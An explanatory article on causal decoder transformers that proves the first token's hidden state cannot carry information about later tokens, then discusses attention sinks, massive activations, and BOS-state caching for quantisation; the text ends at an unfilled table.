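# Why the first token in a causal language model cannot carry context about later tokens

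## How does a causal decoder turn text into hidden states?

A causal language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most large language models are causal, and most of these use the decoder-only transformer architecture, or "decoder" for short. A decoder gives each piece of the text its own position, and at each position it keeps a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. The architecture prevents each position from receiving information from later positions. Since the first position has no earlier positions either, it receives no information from any other position.

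### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, which is a program separate from the network, first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. *核心概念* ("Core Concepts"), a documentation page for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example "tokenization", which the Qwen tokenizer splits into "token" and "ization", two of the 151,646 entries in its vocabulary. Short common words usually get one token each, so the sentence "The cat sat" becomes three tokens.

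Many models then expect a special marker in front, the beginning-of-sequence token or BOS token, which stands for no word. With it the input has four positions: the BOS token at position 0, "The" at position 1, "cat" at position 2 and "sat" at position 3. (Some authors count from one, and their position 1 is the same place as position 0 here.)

The network first looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, for every entry in the vocabulary. This vector doesn't depend on the surrounding tokens, so "cat" gets the same one after "The" as after "Schrödinger's". Some older models, including GPT-2, add a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

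From then on, each position has a vector of the same length, which the layers revise in turn. A hidden state is the vector for one position after a given layer. Some papers use the term for the whole table of vectors at a layer, with one row per position.

### What one layer does

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the arithmetic for Meta's Llama models, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral. A layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and both update a hidden state h in the same way:

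h_new = h + F(norm(h))

Here F is the block's computation. The model adds its output to the old hidden state, and the running total is called the residual sum. Apart from a learned scale for each coordinate, the norm rescales the vector to a fixed length, so the block receives the vector's direction but not its original length.

Attention works with three projections of each normalised hidden state. The model multiplies the state by three weight matrices and obtains a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To update "cat", it takes the query of "cat" and computes the dot product with the key of each position, where a large product means a close match. It divides these scores by √d, d being the length of a key vector, and passes them through the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into weights that sum to one. The output for "cat" is the average of the value vectors under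 those weights. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

The matrix M is the causal mask, the rule that a position may attend to itself and earlier positions only. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, write it with a 0 where a position may attend and −∞ where it may not. For the four positions of the example it looks like this:

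| Query from ↓ / key from → | 0: BOS | 1: "The" | 2: "cat" | 3: "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: BOS | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| 1: "The" | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| 2: "cat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| 3: "sat" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The softmax exponentiates every score, and the exponential of −∞ is zero, so a masked position gets a weight of exactly zero. Suppose the query of "cat", after the division by √d, scores 2 against the BOS token, 1 against "The", 0 against itself and 3 against "sat". Without the mask, "sat" would get a weight of about 0.64. With the mask, its score becomes −∞, and the BOS token, "The" and "cat" get weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

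The mask exists because the model learns to predict every token of a training text in a single pass. From the hidden state at "cat", for example, it has to predict "sat". If "cat" could attend to "sat", that hidden state could already contain the answer.

An attention block runs many of these operations in parallel, called "heads", each with its own projection matrices. Another matrix combines the outputs of all heads into one vector for the residual sum. Llama models also rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position, which lets word order affect the scores. The rotation does not change the values or the mask.

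The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, using the same weights for all of them. It expands the vector to three or four times its length, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back. Llama 2 7B has 32 such layers. After the last layer, the model normalises each hidden state once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. At position 3, these scores rank the candidates for the token after "The cat sat".

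In a standard decoder, attention is the only one of these steps that moves information between positions. The embedding lookup, the normalisation, the feed-forward block and the residual sum all work on one row at a time. Without the attention blocks, a decoder would process "The cat sat" as four unrelated calculations. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) likewise describes attention as the only mechanism that mixes information between tokens.

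The hidden state at one position can contain information about another token only if, at some layer, an attention head put nonzero weight on a position that already held that information. The mask determines which positions each head can put weight on, and therefore which paths information can take between positions.

When a model generates text one token at a time, it stores the keys and values of all earlier positions in a key-value cache and computes new ones only for the newest position. It can reuse the old entries because the causal mask prevents a new token from changing anything at earlier positions.

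### Which models start with a BOS token

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *What Makes Position Zero Special?* that Llama and Mistral models begin every sequence with a BOS token, while Qwen and Pythia models do not. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) found the same division among the five models they tested. The tokenizers of two Llama models and one Mistral model prepend the token, while those of Qwen2-7B and pythia-1b do not.

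In Meta's prompt-format guide *Llama 3.1*, which also covers Llama 3.2, every prompt starts with a begin-of-text marker, for both base and chat models. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* equates that marker with the BOS token for Llama 3, and Meta kept it in Llama 4. By contrast, Qwen's documentation lists "no bos token" and explains that the models' training sequences do not begin with a fixed token.

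The division is less clean in practice. Qwen's chat format opens every turn with the same control token, so position 0 holds the same token in every conversation with a Qwen chat model, even without a BOS token. For Llama 2's training data, Meta put a BOS token before each paragraph and then cut the text into chunks of equal length. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) points out that this left a mostly random token at position 0 during training. A model may therefore receive prompts that start with a BOS token even though most of its training sequences did not.

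### Attention sinks and massive activations

That remark about Llama 2 is a side point in a paper much better known for the term in its title, "attention sinks". Xiao and colleagues wanted language models to run over endless streams of text, but the key-value cache made this difficult because it grows with every token. An obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent entries.

Llama-2-13B predicted text badly when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, reaching a perplexity of 5,158 on a book of 65,000 tokens. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) When Xiao and colleagues kept the entries of the first four tokens together with the latest 1,020, perplexity dropped to 5.40. It rose only to 5.60 when they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, so the words hardly mattered. The attention maps of the smaller Llama-2-7B suggested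 why. Beyond the bottom two layers, heads throughout the model put heavy weight on the initial token, whatever it was. Xiao and colleagues called such tokens attention sinks.

An attention sink is a position that receives a large share of attention whether or not its content is relevant. Other researchers had seen the pattern earlier and called it "null attention" or a "no-op", as Barbero and colleagues recount, but the 2023 name became the common one.

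Qiu and colleagues measured attention in a model with 15 billion parameters (cited in Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). The first token received 46.7% of the attention on average over all layers, and 83% in one layer.

Another common measure counts heads with a sink instead of adding up attention. Gu and colleagues count a head as having a sink if the first token receives an average weight above 0.3. Kiya and colleagues applied this criterion to Llama-3.2-3B on 64-token passages and found sinks in 98.8% of the heads. At that length, a head that spread its attention evenly over the positions available to it would give the first token an average weight of about 0.07.

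Barbero and colleagues report two measures for Llama 3.1 405B that are easy to confuse because both are about 80%. The first is the share of attention that falls on the BOS token in a typical prompt (almost 80%), and the second is the share of heads that form strong sinks (80%).

Hidden states at sink positions also contain unusually large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations, meaning single coordinates of a hidden state, are far larger than all the others. They call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least around 1,000 times the median at that layer. They describe this definition as loose, but the activations they found clearly meet it. When they ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B, at most four of roughly 40,000 activations at a middle layer were massive, and the largest was about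 2,000, while the median was 0.2.

These activations always lay in the same two coordinates and occurred at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break. In the larger LLaMA2-13B, they occurred only at the starting token. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes massive activations as pervasive in large language models, so they are not limited to models from 2023.

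### Looking inside a hidden state

A hidden state is a list of numbers, and nobody can tell what information it contains just by looking at it. One standard tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input from hidden states. For example, they might collect the hidden states at one layer and one position for a few thousand texts, half of them about animals, then train the probe on most of these and test it on the rest. If the probe beats chance on the test texts, the hidden states at that position carry some information about the topic. A probe at "sat" could well succeed, since "sat" can attend to "cat".

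The top row of the mask has a single 0, in the first column, so the BOS token at position 0 can attend only to itself. Its hidden state therefore contains no information about the text that follows, even though later tokens attend to it more than to any other position, across many heads. Heavy attention to a position is thus not enough reason to put a probe there.

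## Why does the first position hold nothing about the text that follows?

The top row of the mask prevents position 0 from receiving information from later tokens in a single attention block. This remains true when a decoder stacks dozens of blocks, even though information can then travel in several hops. One layer may copy something from "The" to "cat", and a later layer may copy it from "cat" to "sat", but no number of layers can carry information about "sat" back to position 0. This can be proved layer by layer.

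### The proof

Let x₀ be the first token and h₀ the hidden state at position 0. The claim is that after every layer, h₀ depends only on x₀ and the model's weights.

Before the first layer this is true because h₀ is just the embedding of x₀. (GPT-2 adds its vector for position 0, which is the same for every text.)

Now suppose the claim holds for the state h₀ that enters some layer. The attention block normalises h₀, and it needs no other position for that. In each head, the query at position 0 gets a score against every key, and the mask replaces all of these scores except the first with −∞. One finite score s remains, and the softmax turns it into the weight

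eˢ / (eˢ + 0 + … + 0) = 1

The score s cancels out, so the weight is 1 whether s is 3 or −300. The query, the key and the rotation that encodes position therefore don't affect the result. The head gives weight 1 to the first value vector and 0 to the rest, so its output is the value vector of position 0. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, write this as O₀ = V₀.

A value vector is a matrix times the normalised state, so the combined output of all heads is also a matrix times the normalised state. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun and colleagues fold the value and output matrices of all heads into one matrix, W_VO, and point out that this linear map is identical across all prompts. With FFN for the feed-forward block, the whole layer at position 0 becomes

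a = h₀ + W_VO norm(h₀)

h₀,new = a + FFN(norm(a))

Both lines contain only h₀ and the weights, so the claim also holds after this layer. The same argument applies to each later layer.

These formulas include neither the query and key matrices nor the length of the text. Overwriting the matrices with random numbers in every layer would not change the hidden states at position 0, although it would make the rest of the model's output meaningless. The state at position 0 is also the same whether three tokens follow or a hundred thousand, so it contains no information about how long the text is.

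The same induction gives a weaker result for every other position. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (2025) states the general result that the vector for token s encodes information only from the first token up to token s. At position 0, that range contains only the first token.

### Two texts, worked by hand

A toy model shows the effect of the mask. Its hidden states have two coordinates, and its query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so each position's query, key and value equal its hidden state. Scores are dot products without the division by √d. The model adds the attention output to the old state and has no normalisation or feed-forward block.

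Both texts start with a BOS token whose vector is (1, 0). The second token is (0, 1) in text A and (0, 2) in text B.

| After one layer | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0, with the mask | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Position 0, without the mask | (1.731, 0.269) | (1.731, 0.538) |
| Position 1 | (0.269, 1.731) | (0.018, 3.964) |

With the mask, the BOS token attends only to itself, with weight 1. The attention output is (1, 0), and adding the old state gives (2, 0). A second layer would double this to (4, 0), and ten layers would give (1024, 0). These values are the same for text A and text B.

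Without the mask, the BOS token scores 1 against itself and 0 against the second token in both texts. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.731 and 0.269. In text A the output is 0.731 × (1, 0) + 0.269 × (0, 1) = (0.731, 0.269), and in text B the second coordinate is twice as large. Anyone who knew the weights could recover the second token from the second coordinate.

Position 1 differs between the texts with or without the mask. It is the last position, so the mask blocks nothing there. In text A, its scores are 0 against the BOS token and 1 against itself. In text B, they are 0 and 4, which gives the BOS token a weight of only 0.018.

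### The mask as a graph

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, represent the mask as a directed graph, with an arrow from one token to another if the second attends to the first. For the four positions of "The cat sat" with its BOS token, the graph has six arrows, excluding those from a position to itself. Three start at position 0, and none end there.

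Information from later tokens can't reach position 0 by an indirect route either. It can move along one arrow in each layer, so extra layers allow longer paths. But any path from a later token to position 0 must include an arrow into position 0 from a later position, and no such arrow exists.

Wu and colleagues call a node a "center node" if paths lead from it to every other node. Under a causal mask, the first token is the only center node. They prove that in a deep enough stack of attention layers, the context of every token converges towards the first token. Their theorem covers attention-only networks, without residual sums or feed-forward blocks, so it can't provide numbers for Llama. It does show that the first token has the most influence over the others, even though none of them can affect it.

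Other tokens never update the first token, but attention still adds the first token's own value vector in every layer, as it did when (1, 0) became (2, 0) in the toy model. Lee (2025) describes the same graph in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, but slightly overstates the result by concluding that the first token "is never actually updated via the attention mechanism".

### What the proof assumes

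The proof needs three assumptions, and a model that violates any one of them may carry later text at position 0.

1. Every attention layer applies the causal mask. A stricter mask is fine too. Some models use a sliding window, which limits each position to a fixed number of recent tokens, and this leaves the top row as it was. A single exception is enough to break the result, however: Zhu and colleagues lift the mask for the BOS token in just one layer, and its state then varies with the prompt.

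2. Every other operation works on each position separately. A standard decoder meets this condition. A normalisation that averaged over the positions of a text would violate the assumption, even with a perfect causal mask.

3. The token stands at the true start of the computation. If a chat service has already loaded a system prompt from its cache, the first token of the user's message is not at position 0, and it can attend to the whole system prompt. The same goes for a BOS token in the middle of a training sequence, which may attend to the document before it. A BOS token has a fixed state because of where it stands, and the token itself offers no such guarantee.

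A decoder with random weights satisfies these assumptions just as well as a trained one, because none of them concerns what the model has learned.

### One constant or a lookup table

What the result amounts to in practice depends on whether the model always starts with the same token.

If a model starts every text with the same token, as Llama and Mistral models do with their BOS token, then x₀ never varies and h₀ is one constant vector per layer. Llama 2 7B has 32 such vectors, one after each layer, and they are the same whatever text follows. The model's prediction at position 0 comes from the last of these vectors, so the probabilities for the first token after BOS are also fixed.

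Without a fixed first token, h₀ is a lookup table with one entry per layer for each token in the vocabulary. For a Qwen model with 151,646 tokens, position 0 has only 151,646 possible states at a given layer, so they could all be listed. Sun and colleagues placed the vocabulary items of seven models at position 0 and counted how many produce massive activations there. They could cover the whole vocabulary because later text doesn't affect position 0, so they only had to test each token once.

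Information theory makes both cases precise. The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B, on average. Since x₀ determines h₀ completely,

I(h₀; x₁, …, xₙ | x₀) = 0

In words, once the first token is known, its hidden state adds nothing about the tokens after it. A second statement covers any label Y that one might attach to a text, such as its topic, its language or whether its claims are true:

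I(h₀; Y) ≤ I(x₀; Y)

In a causal language model, the hidden state at the first position, h₀, is computed only from the first token, x₀. By the data processing inequality, computing on a piece of data can't add information to it, so h₀ can't contain more information about the later text than x₀ does. A fixed BOS token makes x₀ the same for every text, so h₀ contains no information about any property that varies between texts.

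Without a fixed start token, I(x₀; Y) can be greater than zero because the first token can give information about the rest of the text. Suppose half of a collection is code and half is prose. Half of the code files start with "import", and all other texts start with "The". Given only the first token, the best classifier answers "code" after "import" and "prose" after "The". It is right 75% of the time, and I(x₀; Y) is 0.31 bits. No classifier trained on h₀ can beat this accuracy, whichever layer it uses and however large it is. In general, h₀ can't contain more than the identity of one token, which for the Qwen vocabulary is at most 17.2 bits, spread over a vector of several thousand coordinates.

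*What Layers When* (2025) adds learned gates to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to find out which tokens need which computations. The BOS token gets the highest gate value. Work from 2019 had suggested that BOS tokens accumulate information about the sentence, but *What Layers When* notes that this can't explain why an initial BOS token matters in a model with causal attention.

### Doesn't training let later tokens in?

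Later tokens affect position 0 only through training. The error in predicting "sat" depends on every computation that fed into the prediction, including those at position 0. The training algorithm sends a correction, the gradient, back through all of them, so later tokens help shape the weights that produce h₀.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) studied these gradients in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* and distinguished two reasons why a hidden state may be useful to later positions. In "pre-caching", the model computes something there that only later positions need. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help with the present prediction also happen to help later ones.

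Wu, Morris and Levine tested for pre-caching with a task built from independent random numbers. At each step, the model had to either return the current number x or add up sin(10x) for the ten numbers before it. Computing sin(10x) when x arrives doesn't help with the current answer but saves work later. When the sum was required 30% of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer reached an error of 0.0030. A transformer trained without the gradients from later positions reached only 1.03, little better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. In real language models, they found little pre-caching at the size of GPT-2 and more in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

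So training can teach a position to prepare for later ones. But the position stores sin(10x) for its own x, which contains nothing about the later numbers because the numbers are independent. The same separation appears in the paper's formalism, where gradients run from later positions to earlier ones, while the output at position i depends only on the inputs up to i.

When position 0 holds a BOS token, the input there is the same for every text, so training can only adjust a constant to be useful on average over the training texts. That constant reflects the training data, as every weight does, but it stays the same when the trained model processes a new text.

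*PrefixFlow* (2026) speeds up both the forward and backward passes of training when many examples share the same opening. It computes the opening's keys and values once and reuses them for every continuation. It then accumulates the gradients from all continuations in a common store and sends them back through the opening in a single pass.

The model also learns to predict the first token of the text from the BOS position. This prediction is the same for every text, so at best it matches how often each token opens a training text. Peng and colleagues left this prediction out of the training objective so that the state at position 0 could serve purely as a target for attention. Models trained this way did better than the standard baseline.

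### Checking it on a real model

Anyone with an open-weight model can test the result in a few minutes:

- Write two prompts that share their first token and differ everywhere else. With a BOS token, any two prompts will do.
- Run each prompt and save the hidden states after every layer.
- Subtract the two states at position 0, layer by layer, and note the largest difference.
- Do the same at the last position as a control, where the differences should be large.

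Software that processes several prompts at once often pads the shorter ones with dummy tokens on the left. The first row of the output for those prompts belongs to a dummy token, which is easy to mistake for the first real token.

Zhu and colleagues ran a similar check on a larger scale, using two Qwen models that process images and text. They measured how far the state at the BOS position differs from its average over many inputs, relative to the length of that average, and found the state "nearly input-invariant". When they removed the mask for that position in one layer, the spread in the smaller model rose to about that of an ordinary prompt token.

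The proof shows exact invariance, not near invariance, and rounding is enough to explain small differences in the computed values. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPU software may add numbers in a different order for a prompt of ten tokens than for one of five hundred, so the last digits at position 0 can differ even though the formula is the same.

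BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, makes such differences look more serious than they are. Some coordinates at position 0 are near 1,500, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are 8 apart, so a difference of 8 there may be only one rounding step. It therefore makes sense to divide each difference by the size of the coordinate.

Repeating the test in 32-bit precision helps show whether a difference comes from rounding. *LoopKV* (2026), a paper on cache compression, reports that random changes of one rounding step in the cache shifted a model's output distribution by 1.37 × 10⁻⁴ with BF16 activations and 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit ones, about 60 times less. The experiment used a special kind of transformer that runs its layers repeatedly, but in the subtraction test, too, a difference that comes from rounding should shrink sharply in 32-bit precision. If it stays the same size, one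 of the three assumptions is probably false for that model.

The difference can also be exactly zero. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) describes a system that stores the cache for the beginning of a prompt and later continues from it. On a single machine stage, the result was byte-for-byte identical to the result of processing the full prompt from scratch.

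### Computing the constant once and storing it

If the state at the BOS token is the same for every text, the model can compute it once and reuse it. Later positions use only its keys and values, which can be loaded from a file. For Llama 2 7B, the file would contain 32 layers × 2 vectors × 4,096 coordinates, or 262,144 numbers.

Skipping one token saves a trivial amount of time, but the idea has proved useful for quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits and makes it somewhat less accurate. Errors at the first token are especially harmful because it receives so much attention.

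*IntactKV* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses the original, unquantised model to compute the BOS token's keys and values once, then saves them for the quantised model to load at the start of every text. The third assumption matters here in practice because, as Liu and colleagues note, a stored prefix must start at the first token and have no gaps. Otherwise it would depend on the input.

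They tested the method on LLaMA-7B, whose perplexity on web text is 7.36 before quantisation. Simple rounding to 3 bits raised it to 9.15, and an exact BOS entry lowered it to 8.52, recovering about a third of the loss. With AWQ, a more careful quantisation method, the entry lowered perplexity by less, from 8.26 to 8.12. On the largest Llama 2 model, it made almost no difference, lowering perplexity from 6.05 to 6.04. The stored entry mostly recovers loss that better quantisation methods avoid.

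*PrefixQuant* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to models that also have massive activations at other tokens. In a test with 2,048 tokens on Llama-2-7B, two tokens caused 94.7% of the quantisation error at the second layer: the initial token and an early full stop or line break whose position varied from text to text. The method put a full stop, a line break and a BOS token in front of every input, and stored the keys and values of all three. The large values then stayed within the stored prefix, and the error fell to 0.04, compared with 7.88 for the best earlier technique.

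In this arrangement the BOS token is third in line, so its state does depend on other tokens, but they are the same two every time and the result is still a constant. For Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, a BOS token alone was enough. (Qwen's tokenizer doesn't add one by itself, but any fixed token in that place gives a fixed state.)

Quantisation can also undermine the second assumption. Some methods set their rounding scale during the run, based on the largest and smallest values that occur. If one scale covered all positions, a large value at a later token would change the rounding at position 0. Most of the methods that Chen and colleagues compare avoid this by using a separate scale for each token, and the faster version of *PrefixQuant* avoids it by fixing its scales in advance.

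Newer work on compressing the cache protects the first tokens but doesn't always treat them as constants. *InnerQ* (2026) keeps the entries for a fixed number of initial tokens in higher precision and recomputes them for each input. Recomputing them is necessary if the protected tokens include text after the BOS token. *KVSink* (2025) criticises an earlier method, KVQuant, for protecting only the first token, and aims to preserve attention sinks at other positions as well.

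Storing the BOS entry is a special case of prefix caching, a routine feature of language model serving software. Since keys and values never depend on later tokens, two prompts with the same opening share the entries for that opening. According to *PrefixBench-H100* (2026), the serving program vLLM divides each prompt into blocks of 16 tokens by default and reuses any stored blocks that match. This saves computation on long system prompts, which a service would otherwise process again for every user. Reusing blocks would corrupt the answers if later tokens could alter earlier hidden states, so prefix caching depends on the same property of the mask as the proof.

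Liu and colleagues also trained the stored entries directly, with the rest of the quantised model frozen. Training on 128 sample texts took about ten minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. It helped more when the stored prefix was a whole system prompt than when it was the BOS token alone, presumably because a longer prefix has more numbers to adjust. After this training, the keys and values at position 0 are parameters that the model loads with its weights, and they no longer come from the BOS token's embedding.

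## What does the hidden state at the first position contain instead?

The proof rules out information about later tokens at position 0, but training determines what the hidden state there does contain. In most language models, the state becomes a marker that distinguishes position 0 from nearly every other position. It is a vector with a very large norm that points in almost the same direction whatever the first token is. This marker develops during training from a small side effect of the causal mask.

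Peng and colleagues traced the hidden state at position 0 in Llama models to a mechanism in the first two layers, which they call the P0-Sink Circuit. Attention produces a slightly unusual output at position 0, and the feed-forward blocks amplify the difference until it dominates the hidden state.

### One value vector against an average

At position 0, each head outputs a single value vector, while at every later position it outputs a weighted average of several. Averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector.

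Peng and colleagues capture this in a simplified "cone model". Every value vector has length 1 and consists of a shared part and an individual part:

v_i = αu + √(1 − α²) s_i

Here u is a unit vector common to all tokens, s_i is a random unit vector perpendicular to u, and α sets how similar the value vectors are. Two different value vectors have an expected dot product of α², while each has a dot product of 1 with itself. If a head assigns the weights p_i, its output c = Σp_i v_i therefore has the expected squared length

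E‖c‖² = α² + (1 − α²) E[Σp_i²]

Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its single attention weight is 1 and the squared weights sum to Σp_i² = 1. If every value vector has length 1, its attention output also has length 1. A position that spreads its attention evenly over four tokens has Σp_i² = 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4, and its output is shorter unless all four value vectors are identical.

The middle column below gives the lengths Peng and colleagues measured for the first-layer attention output in Llama-3.1-8B, without a BOS token. The last column gives the lengths their formula predicts with α = 0.67 and perfectly even attention, scaled to match the measured length at position 0.

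| Position | Measured length | Cone model, even attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 32 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The measured lengths fall more slowly at first, which makes sense if attention heads concentrate on a few tokens and so do less averaging than they could. The lengths also fall in the two smaller Llama 3.2 models, from 1.04 to 0.87 in one and from 1.37 to 1.05 in the other.

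The cone model doesn't support Peng and colleagues' further argument that the output at position 0 has a steadier direction from text to text because no context gets mixed into it. Averaging keeps the amount of the shared direction u the same and reduces everything else, so later positions should point more steadily along u. With α = 0.67 and even attention, the cosine between the output and u is 0.67 at position 0 and 0.99 at position 64.

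The evidence for a steadier direction therefore comes from measurements. In Llama-3.1-8B, states at position 0 already point in a fairly stable direction after the first layer. These states also formed a cluster inside the first feed-forward block once the researchers subtracted the output of attention head 29. The subtraction is exact because head outputs add up in the residual sum.

### Cutting a later token off from its context

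There is experimental evidence that the lack of averaging causes the sink, even though the lengths at positions 0 and 1 differ by only 6%. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed the mask of Llama-2-7B so that the token at position 10 could attend only to itself, as the first token does. Later tokens could still attend to everything before them. The isolated token became a new attention sink, and the same happened in Llama-3-8B.

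They then left the mask alone and changed the attention output o at position 10 directly, using the average value vector μ of the layer:

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

Multiplying only the token's difference from the average by λ leaves the average unchanged. As λ grew, the token became a dominant attention sink. Multiplying the whole output by λ did not have this effect.

So length alone can't be the signal. In the cone model, μ corresponds roughly to the shared part αu, and o − μ is the individual part that averaging cancels. Position 0 keeps all of its individual part. The first intervention restores that proportion of individual to shared part at position 10. Plain multiplication probably fails because it enlarges both parts equally.

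Li and colleagues describe the same thing as variance, meaning how much a position's output varies between texts. They measured it on random tokens, since a fixed BOS token always has zero variance. Position 0 had by far the highest variance. According to *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026), this gap exists in a randomly initialised model and may steer training towards using the first token as a reference point.

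The gap is there from the start, but the sink develops slowly. Peng and colleagues trained models with about a billion parameters and measured the share of heads with a sink at position 0. After 20 billion training tokens, the share was 36% with a BOS token and 10% without one. After 100 billion, it was 77% with a BOS token and 80% without one.

They attribute the slow start without BOS to a conflict between two tasks at position 0. The model has to predict the second token from the first, and the gradients for this prediction interfere with those that build the marker. With BOS, the prediction at position 0 is the same for every text, so the model learns it early.

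A change to the architecture can prevent the marker from forming, even with the ordinary causal mask. Li and colleagues trained models with 152 million parameters and added a normalisation that gave every head's output a standard size before the heads were combined. In these models, the strong attention to the first token largely disappeared.

### From a small difference to a massive activation

The amplification happens in the feed-forward blocks. Attention at position 0 reduces to one fixed linear map. Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, this map turns the states of first tokens towards a particular direction s, to which an early feed-forward block responds very strongly.

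A Llama feed-forward block computes two projections of the normalised state h and multiplies them coordinate by coordinate. For the coordinates that become massive, both projections depend on nearly the same direction, so the output is approximately

λ(s · h)²

where λ is a large constant set by the weights. If the component of h along s triples, the output grows ninefold. All the massive coordinates share almost the same s, which explains why they always jump together and in nearly fixed proportions.

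Li and colleagues identified one of the units responsible, neuron 7890 in the second layer of Llama-2-7B. It activates strongly at the first token and hardly at all elsewhere, and its output goes mainly into a few coordinates, including coordinate 2533. After the next normalisation, that coordinate has a magnitude of 1.26, compared with 0.005 for the average coordinate. The attention block in the third layer therefore receives a vector for the first token that is almost zero outside a single coordinate.

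The first position's hidden state keeps its direction through most of the network because later blocks typically add values to its massive coordinates that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those already there. Peng and colleagues argue similarly that, in training, when an update moves a state x by δ perpendicular to its direction, the normalised state moves by about δ/r, where r is the root-mean-square size of x. The same update therefore turns a state ten times as large by only about a tenth as much.

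Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of opposite sign. Sun and colleagues found that these activations start in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and end in the second-to-last, but in Qwen3 8B they don't appear until the seventh of 36 layers.

An unsigned online note from 2026 on Qwen3-8B confirms the isolation result: tokens at positions 1, 4 and 8 became sinks when the mask cut them off from earlier tokens in the first two layers. It also confirms that two of the model's 4,096 coordinates spike at position 0 in the seventh feed-forward block. But it points to a gap in this explanation, because its author found no outlier coordinate in the earlier layers that would explain how the model recognises the first token.

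The note doesn't refute the circuit, because the early signal could be a direction spread over many coordinates, which a search for single outliers would miss. In Llama-3.1-8B, too, the cluster appeared only after the researchers subtracted a head. Still, nobody has traced the signal through Qwen3's first six layers in as much detail as in Llama 2, and the Llama circuit may not apply to Qwen3 without changes.

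Massive activations are a common way to mark the first position, but models can learn others. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation schemes. In the standard version, the largest activation was 3,818, and 46.0% of heads had a sink. Adding a normalisation after each block reduced the largest activation to 520, but 44.7% of heads still had a sink. A third version replaced normalisation with a function that squashes each coordinate separately. Its largest activation was 153, and 61.0% of heads had a sink.

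### Different first tokens, nearly the same vector

With the BOS token removed, position 0 holds different tokens in different texts. Peng and colleagues used this to test how similar the model makes the hidden states of these tokens. They ran 1,024 texts of up to 64 tokens through Llama-3.1-8B and measured the cosine similarity between each text's state at position 0 and the average state there. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way. After two layers, the similarity was close to 1, so the state pointed in almost the same direction whichever token the text started with.

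This test leaves out the BOS condition because the result would be meaningless. With a fixed first token, the cosine similarity is 1 at every layer, even in an untrained network.

The vocabulary test by Sun and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In Llama 2 7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary entries developed massive activations at position 0. The lowest share among the seven models was 98.4%, in two Qwen2.5 models. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their random starting values.

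In such a state, even the identity of the first token is faint. The residual sum still contains the token's embedding and the early updates, but some coordinates are in the hundreds or thousands, so normalising the vector shrinks these earlier contributions to almost nothing.

In a model without BOS, the coordinates that don't hold massive activations can't vanish completely, because the model has to predict the second token from the hidden state at the first position. Late blocks cancel the massive activations just before the prediction, which makes these other coordinates prominent again.

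Some attention heads can also pick up the first token's identity at an earlier layer. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) tests Qwen-2.5-3B on 300 prompts that differ only in their first token, and measures the output at position 64 of heads that attend strongly to position 0. For two heads in an early layer, the first token's identity explained 91% and 86% of the variance along the main axis of the output. At that depth, the hidden states of different first tokens were still distinct enough to change the output of at least these two heads.

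### Does the marker depend on BOS or on the position?

These results suggest that the token matters very little compared with its position. Experiments that remove the BOS token give less consistent results. The table shows the share of heads with a sink at position 0 and the model's loss (its prediction error). Losses are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Sinks with BOS | Sinks without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
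|---|---|---|---|---|
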